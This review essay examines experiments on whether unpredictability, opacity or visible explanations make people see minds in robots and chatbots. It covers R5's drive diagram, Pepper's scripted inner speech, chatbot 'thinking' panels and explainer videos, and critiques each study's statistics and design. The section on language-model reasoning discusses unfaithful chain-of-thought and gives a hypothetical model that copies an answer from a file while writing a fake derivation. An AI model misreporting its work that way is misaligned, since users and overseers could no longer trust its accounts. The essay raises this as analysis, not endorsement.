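Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011), in *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior*, led some participants to expect to interact with a robot. According to Waytz, those who expected to meet an unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more than those who expected to meet a predictable one and those who expected no meeting. This fits the theory well, because unpredictability is a bigger problem for someone who will soon have to deal with the robot.

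The same participants also became more willing to accept the robot, so another possible explanation is that they thought it more human because they liked the idea of it. The review by Waytz and colleagues reports that people see more mind in others they like, and an unpredictable robot may have sounded more interesting to meet.

Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, objected that earlier research had used a pet dog, or a picture of a robot with some text, rather than a real robot. Their participants used spoken commands to steer a LEGO robot past coloured checkpoints and make it shoot balls at a target, while a hidden operator controlled it. For some participants, the robot obeyed every command. For others, it made one consistent mistake, such as turning left whenever they told it to turn right. For the rest, it got 30% of commands wrong at unpredictable moments, and either left the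 mistake uncorrected or corrected it and said "sorry correcting error".

This design separates faults from unpredictability, which the computer survey could not do. A robot that always turns the wrong way is faulty, but its user soon learns what it will do and can avoid the command, as some participants did. Participants anthropomorphised the unpredictable robots more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time). The robot's performance made no detectable difference to how much participants anthropomorphised it.

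The researchers analysed data from only 23 people, about six for each version of the robot. They estimated the study's power at 44%, so if unpredictability had an effect of the size they observed, a study like theirs would fail to detect it more than half the time. The apology is also a problem, because only unpredictable robots apologised, and an apology can make a robot seem more human even to someone who expected the mistake.

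If unpredictability did raise anthropomorphism here, it probably wasn't because people liked the unpredictable robots more. Participants were less patient with them, waiting less time between commands and giving up sooner on a tedious listening task that was supposed to help calibrate the robot's speech system.

People may also respond to why a machine seems to fail. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) found that observers attributed more agency to a NAO robot, a small humanoid, when it seemed to fail through lack of effort rather than lack of ability. A robot that follows a command one minute and not the next has shown that it can follow it, so an observer could conclude that it did not want to. Unpredictability would then raise mind attribution by making the robot look unwilling, even if people felt no wish for control.

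The clearest negative result comes from Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*. They tested whether people anthropomorphise a robot more when its movements do not match theirs, as they should if unpredictability makes it seem more human, or when it moves in time with them, as they should if similarity does. The robot, QBo, was about 46 centimetres tall and had a movable head but no limbs. In one session, the participant and QBo mirrored each other's head movements, and in another, a week earlier or later, they avoided mirroring each other. The participant led in half of the cases and the robot in the other half.

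The researchers analysed data from 53 participants and found no reliable difference between the sessions on two questionnaires about how human QBo seemed. In an indirect test, participants decided how much of a sum of money to give QBo. Their offers did not depend on whether it had moved in time with them, so this test also supported neither prediction. Participants who anthropomorphised QBo more did offer it more.

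Only half of this experiment tested unpredictability. When QBo led, its movements were random in both sessions, and the only difference was whether the participant copied them. Predictability changed only for the 27 participants who led. In one session QBo copied them, so they could both predict and control it, and in the other it moved at random. On a mind attribution scale from 10 to 70, they rated QBo 28.6 on average when it moved at random and 26.3 when it copied them. On the other questionnaire, which ran from 5 to 35, the averages were 8.8 and 8.1.

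These differences are in the direction the unpredictability account predicts, and the copying robot had the lowest average of the four combinations on both questionnaires. But the differences could be due to chance. They are about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, and Heijnen and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.4. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit models with and without an effect, favoured no effect of synchrony by less than two to one on each questionnaire. The researchers took this as confirmation that synchrony had no effect, but odds that low are weak evidence either way.

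Other features of the experiment may have hidden an effect. The experimenters told participants who led that QBo would avoid copying them, which gave them a simple explanation for its behaviour. Participants also saw very little mind in QBo, with average scores of 8 or 9 on a scale that starts at 5. Scores on the mind attribution scale fell by about three points from the first session to the second, more than twice the average difference between moving in time and moving out of time. If a second hour with a robot has a larger effect than the robot's unpredictability, results from a single short encounter may not apply well to machines that people use every day.

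### Unpredictable is not the same as unexplained

None of these results shows that people see more mind in a machine because they don't know how it works. Participants who read about an unpredictable gadget know as little about its inner workings as those who read about a predictable one, so the experiments cannot show how a change in that knowledge would affect mind attribution.

The gadget studies support a link between opacity and mind attribution only if explaining a machine means being able to predict how it will respond. Participants arguably do understand a predictable gadget better in this sense, which is Vaassen's looser one. But the hypothesis is about explanations of a machine's mechanism, and the studies don't support a link for those.

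*Seeing Minds in Others* cites research in which people attributed intentions to a machine to explain its behaviour when they had no better explanation, for example because they lacked knowledge about computers. This fits the hypothesis, but people who know little about computers also differ from experts in other ways.

Heijnen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people worked beside a robot after hearing either that its programming was "biologically inspired" and autonomous or that it was "purely deterministic". Their reaction times showed that those who heard the autonomous description took more account of the robot's presence. The robot did not have to behave differently for the two groups. But neither description would let anyone explain what the robot did, and calling a robot autonomous is almost the same as calling it an agent. The experiment therefore shows that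 what people hear about a mechanism can affect how they respond to a robot, but it does not show that knowing the mechanism has an effect.

The robot that answers yes or no could provide a better test. Its answers would depend on an electronic coin toss, and the experimenters would explain this to only half of the participants. Those participants would know exactly where each answer comes from but still couldn't predict the next one. Both groups should see the same amount of mind in the robot if what matters is unpredictability, but the group that knows about the coin should see less if what matters is not knowing how the robot produces its answers.

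Even this test has a flaw, because telling people about the coin also tells them that the answers are unrelated to the questions. The experimenters could fix this by telling the other half that the answers are unrelated to the questions, without saying what produces them. Any remaining difference between the groups would be much harder to explain without mechanism opacity. The experimenters could also use a robot that always says yes, again explaining it to only half of the participants, to test whether opacity matters when the answers are completely predictable.

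### From gadgets to language models

The evidence that unpredictability raises mind attribution is reasonable for simple machines, but weaker than the number of studies suggests. Five of the six studies from 2010 test for an effect of unpredictability or of the wish to predict. They use several methods, so a flaw in any one method is unlikely to explain all the results, but they come from one group of researchers. The experiments by Eyssel, by Mubin and Bartneck, and by Heijnen and their colleagues use different machines and measures, so they test the same idea without repeating any of the original studies. One found an effect, one found a difference that fell just short of significance, and one found no reliable difference.

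The same theory's claim about loneliness has been tested more closely. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes a study in which lonelier people were more likely to attribute human traits to objects such as Clocky, an alarm clock that runs away so that its owner has to get up. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports a direct replication with a larger sample of 178 people, which found the link again. This result supports the claim about loneliness but not the one about unpredictability, which still needs a direct replication, preferably of the payment study, because that study changes motivation without changing the machine.

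It is also uncertain whether results from gadgets apply to large language models. An unpredictable alarm clock does one of a few simple things, and its owner cannot tell which. Someone who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe cannot predict the exact words, but she can be fairly sure that she will get a soup recipe. She also has a good deal of control, since she can ask for a version without onions and will usually get one. A chatbot may therefore seem quite predictable if people respond to uncertainty about the general course of events, even though the details of almost every reply are unpredictable. The gadget experiments give no evidence about which kind of uncertainty people respond to.

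Mistakes may also make people see less mind in a chatbot. People see little mind in an alarm clock, so when it does something odd they may start to wonder what it wants. A chatbot already writes fluent sentences and answers questions, so a bizarre mistake may remind its user that she is dealing with a program. Under the three-factor theory, the mistake should make her want an explanation and so see more mind. But if she concludes that no person would have made the mistake, she could equally explain it by the fact that the chatbot is a program.

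Researchers could test unpredictability in a chatbot without making its replies worse. Developers can adjust how randomly a language model chooses its words, and with little or no randomness, the same request tends to produce the same reply. Participants could make a request several times and see either one good reply repeated word for word or several different, equally good replies. Those who saw the repeated reply could soon predict it, but neither group would learn how the model produced its replies. If the group that saw the repeated reply saw less mind in the chatbot, predictability would be only one possible reason, because repeating a reply word for word makes even a person sound scripted.

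## What people see in machines that show or explain their decisions

Researchers have also let some people watch a machine make its decisions or hear it explain them. If opacity makes people see minds in machines, these people should see less of a mind than people who get no explanation. Instead, some experiments found no clear difference, and in others they saw more of a mind. But many of the explanations covered what the machine was trying to do and left out how it worked, so these results are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem.

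### A robot with its goals on display

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, used R5, a small tracked robot that searches for humans, as a rescue robot might after a building collapses. Six behaviours, which the researchers call drives, compete to control it. Roam makes R5 wander and steer around obstacles, and Moving So Look keeps its head scanning while it moves. Emergency Avoid makes it back away from anything very close. Protect Motors stops R5 and signals for help if the motors draw too much current, as they would if the robot got stuck. Sleep shuts it down for a while to save the battery. Detect Human takes over when a sensor picks up heat that could come from a person. R5 then moves about and flashes coloured lights to get the person to move in front of the sensor. Movement there confirms that somebody is present.

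Each drive has a priority and a condition that triggers it, and a higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower-priority one. This is simple enough to show on a screen, so the researchers made a diagram in which each drive lit up when it took control.

In their first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with a researcher. The video included the diagram for 23 of them. Afterwards, participants answered yes or no to whether the robot was thinking and rated its intelligence from 1 to 5. They also described in their own words what its task was, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. A researcher who did not know which video the participant had seen gave each of these three answers up to two points for accuracy.

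The diagram helped people understand the robot. Average accuracy was 1.86 out of 6 without it and 3.39 with it. But people were also more likely to say that R5 was thinking when they had the diagram (65%, or 15 people) than when they didn't (36%, or 8 people). Intelligence ratings hardly differed.

This surprised Wortham and colleagues, who had expected people who understood the robot better to use fewer mental words for it, as Weizenbaum would have. They think the diagram showed more planning than people expected, because most people assume getting around a room is easy. Someone who learns how ELIZA works may instead be surprised by how simple it is. If Wortham and colleagues are right, an explanation can make people see more or less of a mind in a machine, depending on how complex they expected it to be.

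The idea is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants what they had expected. They could test it by first asking people how much a robot has to work out to cross a room. If the idea is right, only those who guessed too low would see more thinking in R5 after watching the diagram.

The increase itself is also uncertain. Its p-value was 0.050, right at the usual threshold, and would have been about 0.10 if one of the 15 people had answered no. (*What Does the Robot Think?*, an earlier workshop paper by Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), describes the same 45 people, so it is not a second result.) The researchers then put R5 in a pen at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched it in person, with the diagram on at some times and off at others. Accuracy rose about as much as before, from 1.89 to 3.52. The share who said R5 was thinking rose only from 46% to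 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

Across the two experiments, 21 of 50 people said that R5 was thinking when they had no diagram, and 30 of 50 did when they had one. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the diagram made R5 seem to think more. If opacity were an important reason for seeing a mind in R5, we would expect the diagram to make it seem to think a lot less, and the results are much stronger evidence against that.

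The Bristol visitors' answers are another reason to doubt that opacity mattered much here. With the diagram on, 89% said they understood what R5 was trying to do, compared with 50% when it was off. They also reported feeling happy or excited more often, though this difference just missed significance, and the researchers suggest that people may enjoy having a robot's behaviour explained. The diagram seems to have satisfied the wish to understand, which is one of the factors in the three-factor theory, yet no fewer visitors said that R5 was thinking.

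A defender of the theory could reply that "thinking" is a poor measure of mind attribution, because it can just mean being busy, and the diagram showed that R5 was busy. The unchanged intelligence ratings are consistent with this. Asking whether R5 could plan or feel pain would have been more informative, since few people would say yes just because a light had come on.

### What the labels gave away

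Viewers could read the name of each drive as it lit up, and some of the names suggest a mind. Some refer to sleeping and roaming, which animals do, and a robot that protects its motors sounds as if it cares what happens to them. The word "drive" also brings to mind hunger or ambition. When R5 stopped because its motors were drawing too much current, viewers saw "Protect Motors", which gives a purpose for stopping, whereas "Motor current above limit" would have given the cause. The diagram may have made R5 seem to think because of how the researchers had named the drives.

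The names could also have raised the accuracy scores. A participant who had read "Detect Human" could work out that R5 was looking for people, that its lights had something to do with this, and that the person in the video was there for it to find. She could then answer most of what the three questions asked without having heard of a heat sensor. Higher accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that people understood what R5 was for than that they could explain how it worked. Some still got the purpose wrong. One participant with a technical degree, who had seen the diagram, thought R5 might be making a 3D map and wondered whether it was about to throw something into a bucket.

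The diagram still revealed part of the mechanism, since anyone who watched it for five minutes could see that R5 switches between a handful of fixed behaviours. Weizenbaum thought such discoveries make a program seem less intelligent, but that did not happen here.

An experiment could test how much the labels mattered by showing some viewers the original names, others technical names such as "heat sensor triggered", and others only "Routine 1" to "Routine 6". If R5 seemed to think just as much with the technical names, its visible activity would explain that impression better than the wording would.

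### Robots that talk to themselves

Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, found that having a robot speak its plan aloud improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display had. The speech had no significant effect on their emotional response, though it may have made them feel slightly more positive about the robot.

*Using Other Minds*, Wortham's doctoral thesis, reports that speech also made people who watched the robot on video much more confident that they understood it. Yet average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of his experiments, with or without speech. Wortham suggests that talking robots may deceive people more easily than silent ones.

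This matters for the hypothesis because people can feel that they understand a machine without being able to explain it. Someone who wrongly believes that she understands a robot no longer feels a need to explain it, so the three-factor theory predicts that she is less likely to see a mind in it. But she can't explain the robot any better than before. An experiment that only asked people whether they understood the robot would wrongly count her as understanding it.

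In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023) had 51 people set a virtual table on a tablet with another robot, the humanoid Pepper. Pepper spoke to everyone, but for 33 of them it also talked to itself, in an altered voice and with its lights in rainbow colours. Nothing it said revealed how it worked. If one of these 33 asked it to put the knife on the wrong side of the plate, it asked aloud whether they were testing it. If they insisted, it said that it did not want to disappoint them.

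Participants rated Pepper before and after working with it, about two weeks apart. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings of how alive it seemed rose from 3.20 to 3.76 among those who heard it talk to itself, and from 3.46 to 3.51 among the others. Ratings of its intelligence also rose in the first group but fell slightly in the second. Anthropomorphism rose more in the first group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

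Pepper's private remarks were scripted, with each event on the tablet triggering a stored sentence. This mechanism is even simpler than ELIZA's. A participant who heard Pepper say it did not want to disappoint him learned nothing about the mechanism, and may well have come away with a false idea of why Pepper obeyed. The private remarks also added to the amount Pepper talked, and they were friendlier and more personal than what it said to its partner. People may simply find a chatty robot more alive. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because many people in the comparison group dropped out after the first questionnaire.

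### A robot that gives reasons for its moves

In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) had two simulated robots play a version of tic-tac-toe with nine small boards inside a large one. The 92 participants watched three short clips and bet on which robot would win each game. For 61 participants, one robot explained its moves and the other only announced them. For the other 31, both robots only announced their moves.

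On an anthropomorphism scale from 5 to 25, robots that explained their moves scored 12.42 on average, and the robots they played against scored 10.97 (p = 0.043). This difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the red and blue robots. No two individual robots differed significantly. The explaining robots also seemed more lifelike than the blue robots that only announced their moves, but not significantly more lifelike than the red ones. Participants seem to have preferred the red robot even without explanations. When neither robot explained anything, they placed 57 of 93 bets on red, although both robots used the same program.

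The explanations did not make a robot seem better at the game. Participants rated the explaining robots as no more intelligent or competent than the others, and placed about half of their bets on them (90 of 183). If people had taken the explanations as a sign of careful planning, they would probably have bet on the explaining robots more often.

The robot's moves and explanations came from separate programs. A neural network trained on 80,000 games chose each move, using the state of the board to give every possible move a probability. A second program then used 12 hand-written rules to pick a justification that fitted the board and the chosen move. If the move stopped an opponent with two marks in a row from completing the line, the robot said, "I have blocked my opponent here", and added that the opponent could no longer win that board.

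The move did block the opponent, so the statement was true. But the rules had no access to the network, so they could not show whether it chose the move for that reason. There is some reason to think it did. Half of the training games were against an opponent that won or blocked a small board whenever it could, so the network had many chances to learn the value of blocking. However, the robot would have given the same explanation if the move had blocked the opponent by coincidence.

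A participant who heard the explanations therefore knew as little about the network as one who did not. As Ambsdorf and colleagues point out, the explaining robot also said more. It talked about opponents, chances and winning. The researchers could separate these effects by adding a third robot that made an equally long remark with each move, such as how many squares were still free, but gave no reason for the move. If that robot seemed just as human as the explaining one, the amount of talk would explain the result.

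### Mechanisms and reasons

A mechanism explanation and a reason explanation can both be correct about the same event. R5 stopped because the current in its motors passed a threshold, and it stopped to protect its motors. The reason explanation is true because an engineer set the threshold for that purpose. Someone who knows only the reason can predict that R5 will stop when it gets stuck. But she doesn't know that it measures current, so she wouldn't understand why it stopped on a flat floor when a worn motor drew too much.

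Explaining a robot's actions by giving its reasons gives people a goal to attribute to it, but doesn't tell them how it works. If people see more of a mind in the robot after hearing its reasons, this doesn't count against the hypothesis, because they still can't explain how the robot works. But it would mean that a designer who adds such explanations to make a robot seem less like a person may make it seem more like one.

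Designers also have an incentive to build machines that give reasons, because people expect them. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots and asked what explanation they would expect from it for various chores. Most of the 1,800 answers implied that the robot could perceive, want or think something, but few mentioned feelings. This was true even for the least human-looking robot, though answers implying such abilities were more common for robots that looked more human.

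The researchers counted generously, taking "The fridge was empty" as a sign that the robot could perceive things and "To keep the plant healthy" as a sign that it had desires. People could say the same of a fridge sensor or an automatic watering system without seeing a mind in either. The question "Why did the robot do it?" also prompts people to give a purpose. Even so, only a minority answered that someone had programmed the robot to do it or that a sensor had set it off.

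### One system, two descriptions

A fair comparison would describe the same system in mental words to some people and in mechanical words to others. Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Mindful Explanations*, came close to this. They first wanted to know which mental words researchers use themselves, so they took 3,533 papers on explainable AI, the field that develops ways of explaining what AI systems do, and sorted sentences about models and algorithms into groups with similar wording. In the groups they read closely, they found mind-attributing language of three kinds:

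- **Metaphor** (199 sentences): the model "learns" or "predicts".
- **Agency** (85 sentences): the model "makes decisions".
- **Awareness** (73 sentences): the model "considers" something or "takes it into account".

A specialist is unlikely to take "learn" and "predict" literally, because both words have settled technical meanings in AI research. "Consider" has no such meaning, so even a specialist has to guess what the model did. The counts do not show how common this language is, because the researchers closely read only 46 of 835 groups and chose some of those because they used mental vocabulary.

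One experiment used new versions of Stuart and Kneer's story about a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, with an AI model managing the potato fields. Some participants got no explanation of the model. Others read that it "can make decisions" and "considers" the pollution. A third group read that it takes agricultural data as input and calculates which fertiliser gives the highest yield, and that the information about pollution influences its output. Participants then rated whether the model was aware of what might happen. The analysis covered 199 people, including two further groups who read the original story about the robot Jarvis.

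People who read the mental wording rated the model's awareness 0.84 standard deviations higher than people who got no explanation (95% interval 0.41 to 1.28). Those who read the mechanical wording rated it 0.23 standard deviations higher, but the interval ran from −0.20 to 0.67, so the mechanical wording may have had no effect.

In the first result, people who read that a model considers the pollution may just have been repeating the story when asked whether it was aware of the danger. The groups who read about Jarvis did much the same. They rated his awareness 2.70 standard deviations lower when the story said that he did not know about the pollution than when it said that he did.

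The mechanical wording matters more for the hypothesis, because it explains a process and people still did not see less awareness in the model. But the explanation is thin. Almost any program takes in data and performs calculations, so participants who read this could hardly explain the model's choice better than those who did not, and nobody checked whether they could. Unlike the version without an explanation, the description also mentioned an aim, the highest yield, and implied that the model had information about the pollution. Both additions could have raised awareness ratings and hidden a small drop caused by the explanation.

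Participants also rated how responsible the model was for the harm, and at first the wording made little difference. They then read that the experts who created the model knew about the fertiliser's side effects. After this, people who had read no explanation tended to lower their ratings, while those who had read the mental wording did not. Hindennach and colleagues conclude that mental wording can conceal the responsibility of the people behind a system. They may be right, but the experiment does not establish this, because their estimate of the difference, 0.46 standard deviations, has an interval that includes zero (−0.17 to 1.08).

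### Visible reasoning in language models

Many language models now write out a line of reasoning before they answer, and many chatbots show users some of it. The reasoning might include an assumption, then a problem with it, then a different approach, all written in the first person. It looks like the explanation that opaque systems don't give their users.

A language model's written reasoning is more plausibly an explanation of its answer than the game robot's remarks were of its moves. The 12 rules behind those remarks ran after the network had chosen its move, so they could not affect it. A language model writes its reasoning first, and its answer then depends on all the text so far, including that reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical purpose of this reasoning as giving the model extra room for intermediate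 computation, which tends to make answers more accurate. If a model works out that a train journey takes 95 minutes and then uses this figure in its answer, a reader can see a step that may have affected the answer.

But the reasoning does not explain how the model produced it. The model generates the reasoning through the same computations over the same parameters as the answer, and these computations are no easier to follow when they produce reasoning. A user who reads that the model "reconsidered" its first assumption still doesn't know what in the model led to those words.

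The written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. Lack and colleagues cite studies showing that it is not always faithful, meaning it may not represent the process that led to the answer. They add that it is contentious whether the steps correspond to that process at all.

Suppose a model copies the answer to a maths problem from a file but writes out a derivation as if it had worked the answer out. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would think it had solved the problem, because nothing in the text would reveal the copying. A user therefore can't tell how complete the reasoning is just by reading it.

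Many users never see the full text. Lack and colleagues note that a chatbot may instead show a summary written by a smaller model, or only a label such as "planning" or "evaluating". Such a label resembles "Protect Motors" on R5's diagram, but R5's label lit up because a particular part of its program had taken control. A user cannot tell whether anything in the language model corresponds to "evaluating".

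### Does visible reasoning make a chatbot seem to have a mind?

Lack and colleagues argue that visible reasoning encourages anthropomorphism because it resembles a person thinking a problem through. They base this on how the text looks and report no experiment of their own. Under the opacity hypothesis, visible reasoning could have the opposite effect, since users who feel they can follow the chatbot's steps have less left to explain. Few experiments have tested which effect is stronger.

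The most relevant study is *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026). In it, 234 people in the US asked a chatbot for help with a habit they wanted to improve and with a situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw a panel that showed the chatbot "thinking" for five seconds before each reply. One of these groups saw emotional text, in which the chatbot aimed to be supportive and to validate the user's feelings, and the other saw text about expertise and evidence. The third group saw no thinking. The instructions that produced the replies were the same for all three groups.

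Participants who saw the emotional text found the chatbot warmer and more emotionally responsive than those who saw no thinking. They rated its emotional responsiveness 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 35. The text about expertise did not significantly raise ratings of emotional responsiveness, which averaged 39, but it raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly between the groups.

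The content of the text therefore mattered more for emotional responsiveness than whether the chatbot appeared to think at all. The pause was equally long with both kinds of text, so it cannot explain the difference between them, although a pause can make a chatbot seem thoughtful. One participant wrote that it "made the conversation feel more real and human". Some of the increase may also have come from participants simply reporting what was on the screen, since one statement they rated was that the chatbot "expressed emotions", and the emotional text was full of words about feelings.

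At the end of the study, Cox and colleagues asked participants whether they believed that chatbots have feelings and intelligence, and found no significant differences between the groups. They asked this to check that the groups were comparable, but participants had already seen the thinking text, so their answers are also some evidence about its effect. People can find a chatbot warm and understanding without believing that it feels anything. The study took about ten minutes, which may be too short to change such a belief, and daily use over several months could have a different effect.

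Cox and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schmidmaier and colleagues with a mental health chatbot that showed short inner reflections, such as "That makes me sad", before its messages. The reflections made this chatbot seem more empathetic too. Such a reflection is a claim to have feelings and doesn't explain how the chatbot arrived at its message.

In their experiment, Cox and colleagues generated the thinking text with a separate prompt that asked a language model for a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions. The text played no part in producing the reply, so the experiment tests how people respond to a display of thinking and cannot show how they would respond to a model's actual reasoning. To test that, researchers could show one group of users the real reasoning behind a reply, a second group the same steps without the first person or mental verbs, and a third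 group a progress bar for the same length of time. A difference between the first two groups would come from the wording, and a difference between the second and third from the steps themselves.

Participants did not know that the thinking text was separate from the reply, and some took it for an explanation. One wrote, "I appreciated seeing the chatbot's thought process in formulating the answer", but this participant had not seen the process that produced the answer. The reply was as opaque to them as to someone who had seen no thinking text, though they would probably have said it was clear.

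## What learning how a chatbot works does to people's beliefs

R5's diagram and the chatbot's thinking text accompanied particular actions by a machine. People can also learn how a whole kind of machine works from a lesson, article or video, which is closer to what Weizenbaum had in mind when he explained ELIZA's rules. In two experiments, researchers taught people something about how chatbots work and then asked what they thought chatbots were capable of. Neither experiment found a clear drop in the mental capacities people attributed to chatbots. Surveys comparing people who already know more about AI with those who know less have had mixed results, partly because researchers have measured knowledge in very different ways.

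### Three videos about language models

The first experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took place in November 2024 with 470 US adults. None had a background in computer science, and all rated their own knowledge of AI as very limited or basic. One group watched no video, and the others watched one of three videos. Each video was under five minutes and had the same narrator and a similar passage on how language models learn from huge amounts of text.

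In the machine video, the narrator explained that a language model writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Given "My favorite summer activity is going to the", the model uses an operation called attention to pick up clues such as "summer". It then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and chooses one of the most probable, so it may write "beach" one time and "mountains" the next. The tool video covered what language models are good for and how to word a request. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a language model to talking to a close friend who cares about you, and called the models "social and intelligent beings".

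Chen and colleagues based the three videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The machine video matches the physical stance only loosely. It taught viewers what the program does at each step, which for Dennett belongs to the design stance, and nothing about circuits.

Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The researchers sorted these capacities into three groups according to which ratings rose and fell together. They called one group "emotional", but it also included having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will.

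| Capacities | Average after the companion video | Average in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the ratings even when the researchers excluded the five capacities the narrator had mentioned, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had heard.

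The machine video matters more for the hypothesis, which predicts that people who watched it will see less of a mind in language models than people who watched no video. Chen and colleagues concluded that neither the machine video nor the tool video changed beliefs about mental capacities. The average score was 2.44 without a video, and the published averages imply about 2.38 for the machine and tool groups together. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that the true effect of these two videos could be anything from a drop of 0.25 to a rise of 0.13. A drop as large as the 0.32 difference between people who watched the companion video and people who watched no video is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a somewhat smaller one.

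### Could the ratings have fallen?

On a scale that starts at 1, participants overall rated the language model's emotional capacities at 1.75 on average and its physiological capacities at 1.12. An explanation of how the model works could have lowered the first average by at most 0.75 and the second by at most 0.12, so these ratings are weak evidence about whether such an explanation makes people see less of a mind in it.

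Ratings of cognitive capacities are a better test, because they averaged 4.60 and could have fallen a long way. But these capacities included doing computations and remembering things as well as reasoning. Someone who has just learned that a language model calculates a probability for every word has good reason to rate it higher on doing computations. If they also rated it lower on reasoning, the two changes could cancel out in the average.

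It is also unclear how much the machine video's viewers understood. Chen and colleagues gave them four multiple-choice questions, such as how language models usually select the next word. Only this group answered the questions, so their scores could not be compared with anyone else's. A viewer could also pick "attention" as the name of a mechanism because she had heard the word a few minutes earlier, without being able to say what attention does.

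Suppose she understood everything in the video. She could then explain why a chatbot gives different answers to the same question. But if the chatbot suggested leeks for her soup, she could say only that "leeks" was a probable word, not what made it probable. The video would have reduced mechanism opacity in general but left this reply almost as opaque as before. If the video did so little to help her explain what a chatbot writes, her ratings might have stayed the same whether or not the hypothesis is true.

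The narrator's wording may also have worked against the explanation. The narrator called the first stage of word prediction "context understanding" and compared the model's attention to the way viewers notice clues in a sentence. One multiple-choice question asked which mechanism language models use to "understand the context of a sentence". A viewer could reasonably have concluded that language models understand context, and rated them accordingly.

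Some other results fit less well with effectance motivation. People who watched the machine video were more confident than people who watched nothing that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70 out of 7). Under the three-factor theory, feeling more in control should reduce their need to see a mind, but their tendency to see one did not clearly drop. This is only modest evidence against the theory, because people filling in a questionnaire have no pressing need to control a chatbot.

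Participants who watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings of mental capacities, averaging 4.95 out of 7 compared with 4.47 for those who watched none. The higher average includes people who watched the tool or companion video, which taught them little about how language models choose words. Confidence about what a chatbot can do is therefore a poor sign that someone can explain how it works.

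### Contradictory answers

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the 40 capacities. The companion video raised the ratings again, and the researchers found no evidence that any video's effect had changed in the nine months between the experiments.

Ratings of the same five cognitive capacities were 5.22, down from 5.58 in 2024, while ratings of emotional capacities hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the drop may have come from people becoming more familiar with the technology. But they also changed whom they recruited, from people who said they knew little about AI in the first experiment to people who used language models no more than once or twice a week in the second. People with a low opinion of chatbots may be less likely to use them, which could lower the ratings even if nobody had changed their mind.

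The second experiment also tested how much people rely on a language model. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and before each one they read a reply from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then that the government had completely banned diving there, and then that tour companies take divers to the site.

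Participants gave the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its reply was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. Overall agreement was between 74% and 77% in all four groups, so the videos had no clear effect on it. But contradictions lowered agreement more among people who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%.

The machine video therefore seems to have made people warier of contradictory replies, but it did not clearly reduce how much of a mind they saw in language models. Someone who has learned that a language model writes one probable word at a time has reason to expect contradictions, whatever she thinks about its mind. Being warier did not necessarily make people more accurate, because Theta's contradictory replies were right as often as its consistent ones. Across all groups, participants got about 45% of the questions right with either kind of reply.

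Some participants rated the capacities of language models before working with Theta, and others rated them afterward. Among those who had watched the companion video, cognitive capacities received an average rating of 5.83 from people who rated before and 5.41 from people who rated afterward. Among those who had watched the tool video, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. This is weak evidence that mistakes make people see less of a mind in a chatbot, even though malfunctions seem to have the opposite effect with gadgets. The difference was not significant across all the people who had watched a video (p = 0.17), and there was no error-free version of Theta for comparison.

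### An explanation of a companion chatbot

An earlier experiment avoids the problem of ratings that start too low to fall. In *Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence*, Xu, Bradford and Garg (2023) showed 914 people three text conversations between a user called Casey and a chatbot called Neo, taken from the researchers' own exchanges with two companion apps, Replika and Somisomi. Neo said it would spend the weekend at the beach, offered to hug Casey as Casey's late grandmother used to, and gave advice about a friend who was cheating on her partner.

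Before the conversations, some participants read an explanation of how Neo worked. They read that Neo had learned which words tend to appear together from a huge amount of text, had been trained to link words and emojis to emotions, and stored what users revealed about their hobbies and interests. Others read only a short introduction that called Neo either Casey's "AI friend" or a chatbot in an app. Another group believed that Neo was a person.

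Xu and colleagues expected the explanation to lower both perceived intelligence and perceived agency, but it made no detectable difference to perceived agency (p = 0.83). On a scale from 1 to 4, average agency was 3.21 and 3.33 in the two groups that read the explanation and 3.25 in both groups that didn't. The explanation slightly raised ratings of Neo's social intelligence and of how much people liked it, and made it seem slightly less creepy and less unpredictable. Each of these effects accounted for about 1% or less of the variation in the ratings.

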